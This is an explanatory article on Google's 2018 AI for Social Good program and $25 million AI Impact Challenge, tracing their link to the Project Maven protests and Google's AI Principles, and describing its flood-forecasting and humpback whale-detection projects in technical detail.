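# The Google AI Impact Challenge, the AI for Social Good program and Google's AI Principles

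## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles in 2018

The Google AI Impact Challenge was an open call for proposals that offered $25 million to organizations wanting to use artificial intelligence on social and environmental problems. Google announced it on 29 October 2018 as part of a new program called AI for Social Good, and named 20 winners the following May. The announcement came after Google had spent much of 2018 in a dispute with its staff over military work, and less than five months after it had published a set of AI Principles.

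Google.org, the company's charitable arm, ran and funded the challenge. Google.org took shape in October 2005, when Google pledged 1 percent of its stock and 1 percent of its annual profit to social causes over two decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Google Unveils Philanthropy Plan Valued at Nearly $1-Billion* (2005). Google kept the freedom to invest in companies as well as give to charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Google's executives later considered a separate charity and decided to hold most of the resources outside one, so Google.org is closer to a department of the company than to an independent foundation. By Google's count, Google.org and Google's staff have provided nearly $6 billion since 2004.

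Many of the applicants wanted to use machine learning, in which software learns to make decisions from examples rather than following hand-written rules. In its review of the applications, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google.org found that more than 70 percent relied on existing toolkits such as TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library. Google said it had supplied TensorFlow to the Pentagon as well.

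### The Maven contract

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were collecting more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* described the first task as building software to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. Google joined in September 2017 for 18 months. Its contract ran through another firm, ECS Federal, and barred press releases without mutual consent.

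*Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) quotes internal emails from that month about the deal's expected value. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google, and wrote that as the program grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took that last figure as revenue Google expected, though Black's wording could also describe the Pentagon's budget for the program. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

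In the same thread, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the press would seize on any hint of AI weapons just as the company was promoting "Humanistic AI". "I'd be super careful to protect these very positive images," she wrote. Google executives were thus worried about Maven's effect on the company's image months before the staff protests began.

Google staff heard about Project Maven in late February 2018 through an internal mailing list. The press reported it on 6 March, and Google confirmed its involvement to Vanian the same day (*Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, 2018). A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing open-source TensorFlow tools for recognizing objects in unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a person to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only".

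That description left out a good deal of engineering. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept also obtained, Google engineers worked continually with the military on the product, including its user interface, and visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use it. In emails reviewed for Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, a Google employee on the project promised a "Google-earth-like" surveillance system.

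### The protests and the decision not to renew

In an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and that it draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes both demands in full.

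Greene had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. They also did not accept that Amazon's and Microsoft's involvement made Google's less risky, given Google's reach into the lives of billions of users.

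Counts of the signatures differ because staff kept signing for two months. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 on 4 April. The count was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and over 4,000 by the start of June. Some later accounts, including *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), date the final number to April.

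About a dozen employees resigned in May, and several gave Gizmodo (2018) reasons that went beyond drones. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to someone's death. Others complained that executives had become less open about contentious business decisions and less willing to hear objections. Gizmodo also noted that the protesters faced a difficulty, because if Google was supplying only open-source software, the military could keep using it even if Google withdrew.

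The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons, supported the employees with an open letter. It asked Google to end the Maven contract, to commit not to develop military technologies or let the military use the personal data it holds, and to back a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 90 academics had signed when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*; by 25 June ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* had 1,179 names. The academics argued at greater length than the staff had, saying that as commanders came to trust the object recognition, they would be tempted to drop the human review that Google was citing in its defense.

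Greene told a staff meeting in April that she was sorry Google had signed the Maven contract without ethical principles, and that it was now drafting them and would take on no similar work until it had them, according to a Defense One story that Fortune (2018) summarized. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) cites people familiar with a meeting on Friday 1 June, at which she told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Greene reportedly gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018).

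This only partly met the employees' first demand, which was for cancellation. Greene (2018) was "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts" in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, and Google kept working on Maven for another nine months.

### The principles of 7 June 2018

Pichai published the principles six days after Greene's announcement. The first of their two parts lists seven objectives against which Google committed to assess its AI applications. The applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses that are consistent with the other principles.

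The second part names four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies that cause "overall harm" or are likely to. Where a project carried a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
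3. Surveillance technology that collects or uses information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Each of these exclusions has a qualifier that narrows it considerably. The first depends on Google's own weighing of harms and benefits. The second covers only things whose principal purpose is to injure people, a much narrower category than all warfare technology, which the employees had asked Google to ban. The third allows surveillance that breaks no accepted norm.

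In the same text, Google listed the military work it meant to keep, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to "actively look for more ways" to help. Fortune (2026) wrote that the backlash made Google wary of any project for the US defense industry, but what Pichai published shows little sign of this.

Google employees immediately asked whether the principles would have ruled out Maven itself, and the text does not settle the question. Maven's software labeled objects for analysts, so Google could argue that the software's principal purpose was to inform. An opponent could reply that in a drone campaign, labeling a truck directly facilitates an attack on it. The surveillance clause does not settle the question either. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who helped write the academics' letter, told Gizmodo that governments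 dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. He said that on one reading of the clause, Google should have rejected Maven.

Other readers also found the wording unclear. Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google had not specified the accepted norms at a time when the United States was rewriting many of them. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, credited the company with a good effort in *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI* but found the list of exclusions ill-defined. A critique in The Conversation asked who would decide what counted as "appropriate" human direction and control, and on what basis. One Google employee called the principles "a hollow PR statement", while another thought they were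 a good start.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, called the principles "well thought-out and promising" on many fronts and recommended that other technology companies consider similar ones (EFF 2018). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also welcomed the pledge. EFF's main complaint was that Google had not committed to independent, informed and transparent review, so outsiders would have to trust that it was applying the principles.

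### Enforcement and the JEDI withdrawal

In December 2018, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, Walker (2018), described how the company was enforcing its AI Principles. Three groups now reviewed new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation team" of social scientists, ethicists, lawyers, human rights specialists and others made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical and other specialist advice. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including any that affected several products.

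Google reported that its reviewers had by then completed more than 100 reviews, judging the scale, severity and likelihood of each project's best and worst outcomes. Most projects fitted the principles. The company changed some, such as its lip-reading research, where it spelled out the benefits for people with disabilities and the limits of the model. It held back a few, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service.

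Google held back facial recognition that it could have sold, so the review process did constrain the company to some extent. But the update describes only a few of the cases, and every reviewer in the three groups worked for Google or its parent. Google also promised an outside advisory group, which it announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later.

In an email to staff about the end of the Maven contract, obtained by The Intercept (2019), Walker wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, even after a year of protest. The approval follows from the seventh objective, under which Google considers whether it is "providing general-purpose tools" or building something to order, and is more permissive about general-purpose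 tools such as standard servers. In their letter, employees had taken the opposite view: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

Google had made an earlier and much larger decision in October 2018, about three weeks before it announced the challenge, when it withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Black's emails had described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. Google withdrew days before the bidding deadline. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, it said that it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its principles and that parts of the work lay outside the government certifications it held. A Google representative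 added in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* that the company would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had let several vendors share it.

The missing certifications may have been reason enough for Google to withdraw, so it is unclear how much its principles mattered. Google may also have had little chance of winning, and so little to lose by withdrawing on principle. Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud products for secret data while Google had nothing similar, and several competitors believed Amazon had an advantage.

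But Google's interest in a share of the contract also fits the ethical explanation. A sole supplier would have hosted whatever the military ran, including weapons systems that did not yet exist, while a firm supplying one portion could choose which work to take. The principles probably influenced the decision, but Google's statement does not show how much. The stated reason alone caused offense in Washington. In *Google announces withdrawal from DoD’s JEDI cloud contract* (Wagner, 2018), Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, called relations between Google and the department "quite fraught".

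### What "socially beneficial" required

Maven and JEDI both raised the question of what Google would refuse to do. The first objective in its AI Principles, "Be socially beneficial", also sets a test for whether a project may go ahead. Google commits to considering a broad range of social and economic factors and to proceeding where it believes "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The heading alone sounds more like a promise of good works, which makes the AI for Social Good program, launched that autumn, easy to read as its fulfillment.

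A profitable product can pass that test. Maven might have passed it too, if one accepts Greene's statement that "saving lives was the overarching intent". The passage does not require Google to fund a charity or start a humanitarian project. The closest it comes is Google's statement that it will keep evaluating when to offer its technology "on a non-commercial basis". Whether Google followed the principles therefore did not depend on how much it gave away.

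## Google's own projects: flood forecasting and whale-song detection

Besides the grant competition, the AI for Social Good program included work that Google's engineers were already doing. Google named three examples in its launch announcement, *AI for Social Good*: "forecasting floods, protecting whales, and predicting famine". Google had started its flood initiative in 2017, and a government scientist had brought it the whale recordings in January 2018, so neither project can have begun as a response to the Project Maven protests. Google joined a famine-prediction partnership only in September 2018, five weeks before the launch.

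### Finding humpback song

Ann Allen joined the Hawaii-based whale research program of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in 2017. Whales spend little time at the surface, so NOAA listens for them with microphones on the seabed, and by 2018 it had almost 170,000 hours (more than 19 years) of audio. In NOAA Fisheries' *OK Google* (2018), Allen recalls that her father asked why she didn't get "those Shazam or Google people" to help, and that she had no good answer. According to Schlossberg's *A.I. Is Helping Scientists Understand an Ocean's Worth of Data* (2020), a friend at Google put her in touch with the company's AI group, which she approached in January 2018.

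Humpbacks were a difficult species to start with because their song varies between populations and changes over the years, while blue and fin whales repeat much the same call. Existing detectors missed many calls or needed so much tuning and checking by hand that they saved little time.

*Acoustic Detection of Humpback Whales Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Harvey, 2018) explains how Google's engineers turned the task into image recognition. They reduced the recordings from 200,000 samples a second to 10,000, which loses little because most of the energy in humpback calls lies between 100 and 2,000 hertz. They then converted the sound into spectrograms, which are images of its power at each frequency over time. A humpback note appears as a shallow arc. The engineers used ResNet-50, a neural network designed to classify images that also works well on sounds other than speech. They trained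 it on the 0.2 percent of the data that people, mainly Allen, had labeled by hand.

Noise caused the worst errors. Boats and recorders give off a steady hum that appears in a spectrogram as a horizontal line, and early versions of the model confused these lines with the nearly horizontal parts of a whale call's arc. The engineers addressed this with per-channel energy normalization, which divides the energy at each frequency by a running average of the recent energy at that frequency. This reduces a constant hum to a low, nearly constant value, so a call that rises and falls stands out. The change cut the error rate by 24 percent.

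Averaging the model's scores over a longer stretch of time also helped, making false alarms much rarer. Each image covers only a few seconds, but a song can last more than 20 minutes, and the next note often starts within two seconds of the last, so a real call tends to have others around it.

On 75-second test clips, the model achieved over 90 percent precision and over 90 percent recall. Precision is the share of flagged clips that contain song, and recall is the share of clips with song that the model flags. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 clips contain song and the model flags 200 clips, 180 of them correctly, both measures are 90 percent. The other 20 flagged clips are false alarms, and the model misses 20 clips with song. Harvey warned that the training and test recordings came from similar equipment and conditions, so the model could do worse elsewhere.

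Precision also depends on how common whale song is in the recordings. If only 7 clips in 1,000 contained song and the error rate stayed the same, the model would find about six of them but also raise about 25 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 20 percent.

NOAA and Google ran into this problem at Kingman Reef, 1,500 kilometers from the nearest known humpback breeding area. Their joint paper, *A Convolutional Neural Network for Automated Detection of Humpback Whale Song* (2021), covers more than 187,000 hours of audio recorded at 13 sites between 2005 and 2019. By then the teams had improved the model, mainly through active learning. They ran it over the whole archive, had experts label a selection of high-scoring clips, about half of which were false alarms, and retrained it with those corrections. The model's average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of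 recall, was 0.97 overall but 0.46 at Kingman Reef. An earlier algorithm designed for humpbacks scored 0.74 overall.

That was still good enough to narrow the search. People checked the flagged clips by hand and confirmed faint song on 18 days between December 2011 and March 2012, in a region with no historical record of humpbacks. The model's detections also showed a decline at Kona, off the island of Hawaii. The seasonal peak in the share of recording time with song averaged 90 percent before the winter of 2015–16 and 64 percent from then on. Visual surveys had found a similar decline. The model detects whether there is song, not how many whales are singing, so the number of singers could fall a long way before the share of time with song dropped.

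Accounts of the project give different totals for the audio, mostly because NOAA's recorders kept running. Allen gave almost 170,000 hours in 2018, and Schlossberg gave about 180,000 in 2020. Harvey's "15 years" is the total length of the audio NOAA had handed over, about 131,000 hours, not of the whole archive. The 100,000 hours in Google's launch announcement looks like a round number for the same material. Counts of the sites also differ, with Cattiau (2018) giving 12 in *A tale of a whale song* and Allen giving 13 on the same day.

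Google later built an openly available model that covers several species. NOAA used it to look for the "Biotwang", a mechanical-sounding call that an underwater glider had recorded near the Mariana Islands in 2014. NOAA scientists had identified the caller without AI on a 2018 survey, when they found ten groups of Bryde's whales and recorded the call near nine of them. NOAA and Google then ran the model over almost 200,000 hours of recordings in a matter of hours and found the call only around the Marianas and Wake Island, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hey, Google* (2024). The call may therefore belong to a single western North Pacific population, which NOAA could track by sound.

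### The Patna flood pilot

About a fifth of the world's flood deaths occur in India, and Google began its forecasting there. On 18 June 2018 the Indian government published details of an agreement between Google and the Central Water Commission, the national body for water resources. The Commission would supply forecasts of river levels and Google would turn them into maps of the land likely to flood, up to three days ahead, according to IndBiz's *Government to team up with Google for flood forecasting* (2018). The government expected to save the cost of elevation data, computing and ways of reaching the public. The agreement ran for three years and also covered online exhibitions about India's rivers, a minister told parliament (India's Ministry of Water Resources, *Flood Management*, 2019).

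Google ran its pilot around Patna, a city on the Ganges, and sent the first alert in September 2018 after heavy rain, according to Google's *Keeping people safe with AI-enabled flood forecasting*. The Commission already forecast how high the river would rise. Google worked out where the water would go and told people through their phones.

Google's flood simulations needed a detailed elevation map, because an embankment a meter wide can determine whether a village floods. Freely available elevation maps have a resolution of tens of meters. Nevo (2019) describes in *An Inside Look at Flood Forecasting* how Google made its own map from the satellite images behind Google Maps. Its software aligned many images of the same place, taken from different angles, and calculated the height of the ground from the differences between them. Google then removed trees and bridges from the map, since they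 would act as dams in a simulation. The finished map had a resolution of about one meter.

The simulation divides this landscape into small cells and moves water between them according to the Saint-Venant equations, a standard description of shallow water. Water flowing into a cell raises the level there. Gravity speeds the water up on its way downhill, and friction with the ground slows it. The calculation takes a lot of computing, and doubling the resolution multiplies the amount by about eight.

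It also requires a figure for how much water is entering the river, which nobody measures in real time in most of India. *Inundation Modeling in Data Scarce Regions* (Ben-Haim, Anisimov et al., 2019) explains how Google got around this. Google ran simulations in advance for many inflows, let each one settle, and stored the resulting flood map with the water level at the gauge. When a new forecast arrived from the Commission, the system looked up the stored map with the closest level. To allow for errors in the forecast, Google also varied the level at random, counted how often each cell flooded, and used the counts to sort the land into three levels of risk. The method assumes that the river rises slowly, so it suits large rivers such as the Ganges and would not work for flash floods.

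Little of this was machine learning, although Google had put "AI-enabled" in the title of its announcement and, at the October launch, described the system as a combination of physics-based modeling and AI. *ML for Flood Forecasting at Scale* (Nevo, Anisimov and colleagues, 2019) describes the pilot more exactly, as using a model of the physics of water flow "with the explicit goal of preparing the ground for integrating ML models". On past floods, this model achieved over 90 percent recall and over 75 percent precision, at a resolution of 300 meters. When Google presented flood forecasting as an example of AI for social good, the machine learning was still mostly planned, and the achievement was in satellite mapping and computing power.

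### Machine learning replaces the physics model

The physics model went wrong where the elevation map had errors, where embankments broke, or where water came from an unexpected source. Google added a machine-learning model to correct it for the 2019 monsoon. Radar satellites had imaged each location at high water 10 to 40 times since 2014. The new model used these images to learn, for every pixel, the river level above which that spot is usually wet. Google merged the two models' maps. Land counted as "some risk" if either model put it in that zone, and as "highest risk" only if both did.

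The 2019 system covered 11,600 square kilometers, twelve times the area of the pilot, and sent over 800,000 alerts, according to Google's *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting*. Ben-Haim and colleagues reported that the "some risk" zones included 98.6 percent of the land that flooded, and that 79.9 percent of the "highest risk" land flooded. These figures describe different zones, and the "some risk" zone was on average 2.8 times as large as the other. The middle zone better shows the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms. On the map for Patna on 25 August 2019, it included 99 percent of the flooded land, but about two-fifths of the land inside it stayed dry. Google wrote that "incorrect forecasts do more harm than good", and false alarms matter because people stop heeding warnings that turn out wrong.

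In June 2020 Google extended the system to all of India, and that year it also began sending warnings in Bangladesh. Google's *A big step for flood forecasts in India and Bangladesh* puts the Indian coverage at more than 250,000 square kilometers and 200 million people. Google helped target every flood alert that the Indian government sent, but its models made the warnings earlier or more precise only in some parts of that area.

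By the 2021 monsoon Google had dropped the physics model because it was less accurate than machine learning, harder to extend to new places and needed much more computing power. Google had also begun to forecast river levels itself. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes the new system. Its core is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences that carries information forward from earlier steps. The network takes in a week of rainfall and river levels, plus ten days of levels from gauges upstream, and predicts the level for each hour up to two days ahead. Google used its own level forecasts at 167 of the system's 376 gauges and relied on the Indian and Bangladeshi authorities for the rest.

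The level forecasts scored a median of 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average level. Large rivers change slowly, which makes a high score on this scale easier to achieve. Nevo, Morin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a harder baseline, which assumes that the river will stay at its last measured level. Against that baseline, the median score was 0.67, meaning that the network removed about two-thirds of the baseline's squared error. This second score is a better measure of what the network adds.

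The flood maps were weaker than the level forecasts. The maps' median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 69 out of 100.

### Rivers without gauges

All of these systems needed a gauge on the river. Only a few percent of the world's watersheds have one, and public gauge data are scarcest in poor countries. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, in *Nature*) describes Google's next model, which worked without local river measurements. The researchers trained an LSTM on weather and geographic data from 5,680 gauged watersheds and tested it on gauges left out of the training, to imitate ungauged rivers.

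The researchers compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide forecasting system. For floods of a size that occurs on average once every one, two or five years, the model's five-day forecasts were at least about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. The comparison deserves some trust because the co-authors included staff of the European weather center that operates GloFAS, and because GloFAS had an advantage in the test, since its operators had calibrated it on some of the rivers involved.

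The model was better than GloFAS but was not reliable everywhere. For five-year floods, its average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged by region from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means that about four out of five warnings are false and about four out of five floods occur without a warning. In Asia, the model had no statistically significant advantage over GloFAS for five-year or ten-year floods.

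A later version was as accurate seven days ahead as this model had been at five. It allowed Google to expand coverage from 80 countries to 100, and from 460 million people to 700 million, according to Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. By August 2026, Google said its forecasts covered 150 countries with more than 2 billion people. Google now also forecasts flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead, according to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*. Cities rarely have sensors for flash floods, so Google used its Gemini model to extract a record of 2.6 million past floods from news reports, then used that record to train the new forecasting system.

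Google has probably not checked all of its coverage across the 150 countries. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* explains that when Google first offered river forecasts for that many countries, it included places where it had not validated the model's quality. It intended the forecasts for those places for researchers and other experts.

Google's own staff wrote or co-wrote every source for the accuracy figures above, but outsiders can now test the forecasts. Google has published its past forecasts, and in 2026 it released its newer model for others to reproduce (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026, *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources*). An outside team from the Netherlands Red Cross and several universities checked GloFAS and Google Flood Hub forecasts for Mali against river measurements and records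 of flood harm, to help aid workers decide when to act before a flood arrives (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*).

### Predicting famine

Google did not explain the "predicting famine" work in its launch announcement. It was probably referring to the Famine Action Mechanism, which the United Nations, the World Bank and the Red Cross had announced with Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 23 September 2018. The companies were to help build Artemis, a set of models that would forecast worsening food crises. These forecasts would trigger the release of money that donors had agreed in advance. The World Bank (2018) planned to begin in a small group of vulnerable countries. The forecasting system was still being planned at the time of Google's launch, while flood alerts were already reaching phones in Patna.

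### Forecasts delivered and harm prevented

In the 2021 monsoon alone, Google sent about 115 million flood notifications to some 22 million people. It is much harder to establish how much harm these warnings prevented. Nearing and colleagues cite research finding that early warning systems reduce flood deaths by up to 43 percent, and a World Bank estimate that better systems in developing countries would save 23,000 lives a year. Both figures are about early warning in general. In India, where the Commission already issued forecasts, the benefit of Google's system is only what it adds to the official warnings.

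In a survey that Google reported in 2020 as part of research with Yale, 65 percent of people who received a warning before the flooding began took some action, such as leaving or moving their belongings. This makes it plausible that the alerts help, but the survey does not show how many of these people would have acted anyway, after a government warning or after seeing the river rise.

The most striking results come from Kogi, in Nigeria, where the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to pay people before the water rose. Hunt reports that the recipients' incomes more than doubled and that food insecurity fell by 90 percent. But the cash would have helped them buy food even without a forecast. Isolating the forecast's value would require comparing these families with others who received the same money after the flood.

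The whale project is further from preventing harm than flood forecasting is. Cattiau hoped it would one day help ships avoid areas with many humpbacks, as some ships already did for right whales. NOAA and Google have since shown where and when humpbacks sing across much of the Pacific, but protecting them from ships would take a further step, such as changing a shipping route.

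## The October 2018 launch and whether it answered the protests

Google announced AI for Social Good at its offices in Sunnyvale, California, on 29 October 2018. It said it was "unifying" its existing projects under one name, and opened the Google AI Impact Challenge to outside organizations the same day.

Ubergizmo (2018), whose reporter attended the launch, wrote that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, began with a neural network that had helped NASA find two planets outside the solar system. Besides the flood and whale projects, Google showed a microscope that outlines likely tumor cells while a doctor looks through it, and its work with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels by satellite and radio signals. The launch announcement also included projects from outside Google. Two California high school students had built a device to predict which parts of a forest might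 burn, and Ubenwa, a Canadian company, had an app that analyzed newborns' cries for signs of oxygen deprivation.

Yossi Matias, a vice president of engineering, told AI Business (2018) that the company invited outsiders because "Google can't work on everything." He said there were problems Google might not even know about.

### The terms of the challenge

Jacquelline Fuller, the president of Google.org, expected grants of about $500,000 to $2 million each, according to *Google puts up $25 million for AI research to help humanity, Earth* (Baron, 2018). Winners would also get coaching from Google's AI experts, credits and consulting from Google Cloud, and a place on a six-month accelerator course. DataKind, a nonprofit that supplies data scientists to charities, would help tailor further support. In return, winners had to make the AI systems they built open source, VentureBeat (2018) reported.

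Nonprofits, universities and social enterprises could apply, as could ordinary businesses if their project had a charitable purpose. AlphaGamma's *Google AI Impact Challenge 2019* lists the exclusions: individuals without an organization, and anyone based in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. Applicants had until the end of 22 January 2019, Pacific time.

The application form was short for grants of this size. Google estimated in its application guide that the form would take one to two hours to complete. Applicants had to answer in English, and most answers were capped at 150 words. They needed no experience with AI, and Google would consider projects that were still ideas. Google also asked applicants to disclose any commercial deal with the company directly related to the project.

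More than 200 reviewers from inside and outside Google read the 2,602 applications. A panel of Google executives and outside experts then chose among the finalists. Google had said at the launch that this panel would "help us choose", but Fuller (2019), a panel member, wrote in *Google AI Impact Challenge* that it would "ultimately decide".

The reviewers used five criteria, which *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence* sets out in an appendix:

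- **Impact:** the project has a clear route to a significant benefit, and research supports both the account of the problem and the proposed solution.
- **Use of AI:** AI makes possible a solution that would not otherwise exist, and the team has a plan for putting its model to work.
- **Feasibility:** the team has a realistic plan, suitable data and the right expertise, and knows the main risks.
- **Scalability:** the project can grow, or others can copy it.
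- **Responsibility:** the project is consistent with Google's AI Principles and follows its technical advice on responsible AI, and the team has thought about ethical problems.

Applicants had seen a looser version of the second criterion in the guide, which required only that a proposal apply AI to the issue. Almost any entry would pass that test. But the form also included a question about how applicants would solve the problem without AI, so reviewers had something to compare each proposal with.

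Google's report gives an example of a proposal that fails this comparison. Several organizations wanted to use deep learning, a form of machine learning with many-layered neural networks, to match people from an underserved group with the legal information they needed. Suppose one is a tenant facing eviction. A deep-learning system would need many past cases, each labeled with the right advice, before it could predict what to show her, and its choice might not be explainable. With a system of fixed rules, she could enter where she lives and whether and when she received a written notice, then see the guide for that situation. A lawyer could read the rules and correct them. Google's reviewers accepted that deep learning would work, but thought that rules would give similar results sooner and for less money, and would be easier to explain.

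The tenant's need is the same in both cases, so the proposal could score well on impact and still lose because of how it uses AI. It is unclear whether the challenge would have funded the rules-based version. Google's report lists rules-based systems among the "core AI methods", but a tool that people could have built decades ago would be unlikely to meet a standard that requires solutions to be impossible without AI.

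### The principles as a test for applicants

Google had written its AI Principles to govern its own work, but it now used them to judge applicants' projects under the "responsibility" criterion. Every applicant had to tick a box certifying that they had reviewed the principles and that their project would be aligned with them. The form gave reviewers little other information for judging responsibility. Applicants had to name one or two significant risks of any kind, but the question about how their data might be biased was optional.

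Google's report gives differing accounts of how many applications reviewers checked against the AI Principles. Its discussion of responsibility says that Google checked "all shortlisted applications", while the appendix says that reviewers judged every submission on all five criteria, which include the principles. Both statements could be true if the first readers gave a quick score and Google then examined the shortlist more closely, but the report does not describe such a process. On either account, Google checked every project it funded. The report does not say how many applications failed this check.

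The bans on weapons and unlawful surveillance, which had mattered most in the Maven dispute, were unlikely to exclude many charities. The objectives on bias and privacy were more relevant to them because many wanted to use data about patients, students or refugees.

### The dispute over motive

Dean told reporters after the event that the program was "not really a reaction" to recent news, according to a CNET report quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pledges $25 Million for ‘Good’ AI*. Statt's *Google is hosting a global contest to develop AI* quotes more of his remarks: "This has been in the works for quite some time." A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the program was not a response to Project Maven. On stage, Dean had presented the AI Principles without mentioning the Pentagon controversy that led to them.

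Several journalists doubted this account. *Google to give away $25 million to fund humane AI projects* (Associated Press, 2018) said the program "aims to ease concerns" about AI destroying jobs and killing people on behalf of armies. *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018) said it followed "a string of efforts by Google to clean up its A.I. reputation". Gizmodo's headline said Google "Totally Isn't Trying to Make You Forget That Military AI Stuff". VentureBeat suggested that such programs could be good for business "or for appeasing disgruntled employees". None cited a document or an insider on how Google made the decision, so they were inferring the motive from the timing.

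The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Google could have wanted to improve the image of AI without pressure from its staff. Dean came close to stating this motive when he told reporters that Google needed to "show what the potential for AI and machine learning can be". Fei-Fei Li's email about Maven shows that the image of AI was already a concern before the protests. So even a program that Google planned before Maven became public could have been partly about reputation.

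Google did not give the dates needed to check the narrower claim that it planned the program before its staff objected. The Associated Press reported Dean as saying that the program was already in the works before employees raised objections about "the military contract". The phrase most naturally refers to JEDI, which Google had turned down only that month, because the article's preceding paragraph is about JEDI. If Dean meant JEDI, his claim is easy to believe but proves little, because Google could have started planning in the summer, after the Maven protests. Maven could be ruled out as a cause only if the planning began before late February 2018, when staff first heard about that contract.

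The flood and whale projects do not settle whether the launch was a response to the protests either. Both began before the protests, but that does not show when Google decided to combine them in one program or to set aside $25 million. Dean said that "this" had long been in the works, but he supported the claim by describing Google's existing research rather than the planning of the program.

The challenge's fifth criterion is better evidence, because it refers to the AI Principles, which the protests had led Google to write. Whenever the planning began, Google must have settled that criterion after the Maven dispute, which had shaped it.

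### Other reasons for the program

Google also had reasons for such a program that had nothing to do with its staff. Microsoft had started AI for Earth, a $50 million environmental program, in December 2017, and added a $40 million humanitarian program in September 2018, according to VentureBeat. A program for people with disabilities brought Microsoft's total to $115 million, more than four times what Google was offering. AI for Earth began before the press or most of Google's staff knew about Maven, so competition with Microsoft could explain much of Google's interest in such a program.

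Open competitions were also a standard format at Google.org. *Google.org Impact Challenge* describes others in the San Francisco Bay Area and in states such as Nevada and Colorado, where five local nonprofits won $175,000 in grants and training and a public vote gave one of them another $125,000. That listing, from October 2019, does not show which contests came before the AI challenge. But in *Google Will Award $25 Million for A.I. for Social Good*, Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink of Google.org told Wallace (2018) that the challenge continued earlier work on new technology, calling it "a next page in that book".

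Google also had a commercial interest in the program. Matias told AI Business that its gist was "to encourage people to leverage our technology", and an organization that builds its system with free Google Cloud credits may well stay as a paying customer. But the application form let applicants choose rival frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon, even though Detrick wrote that the money was for projects using Google's machine learning technology.

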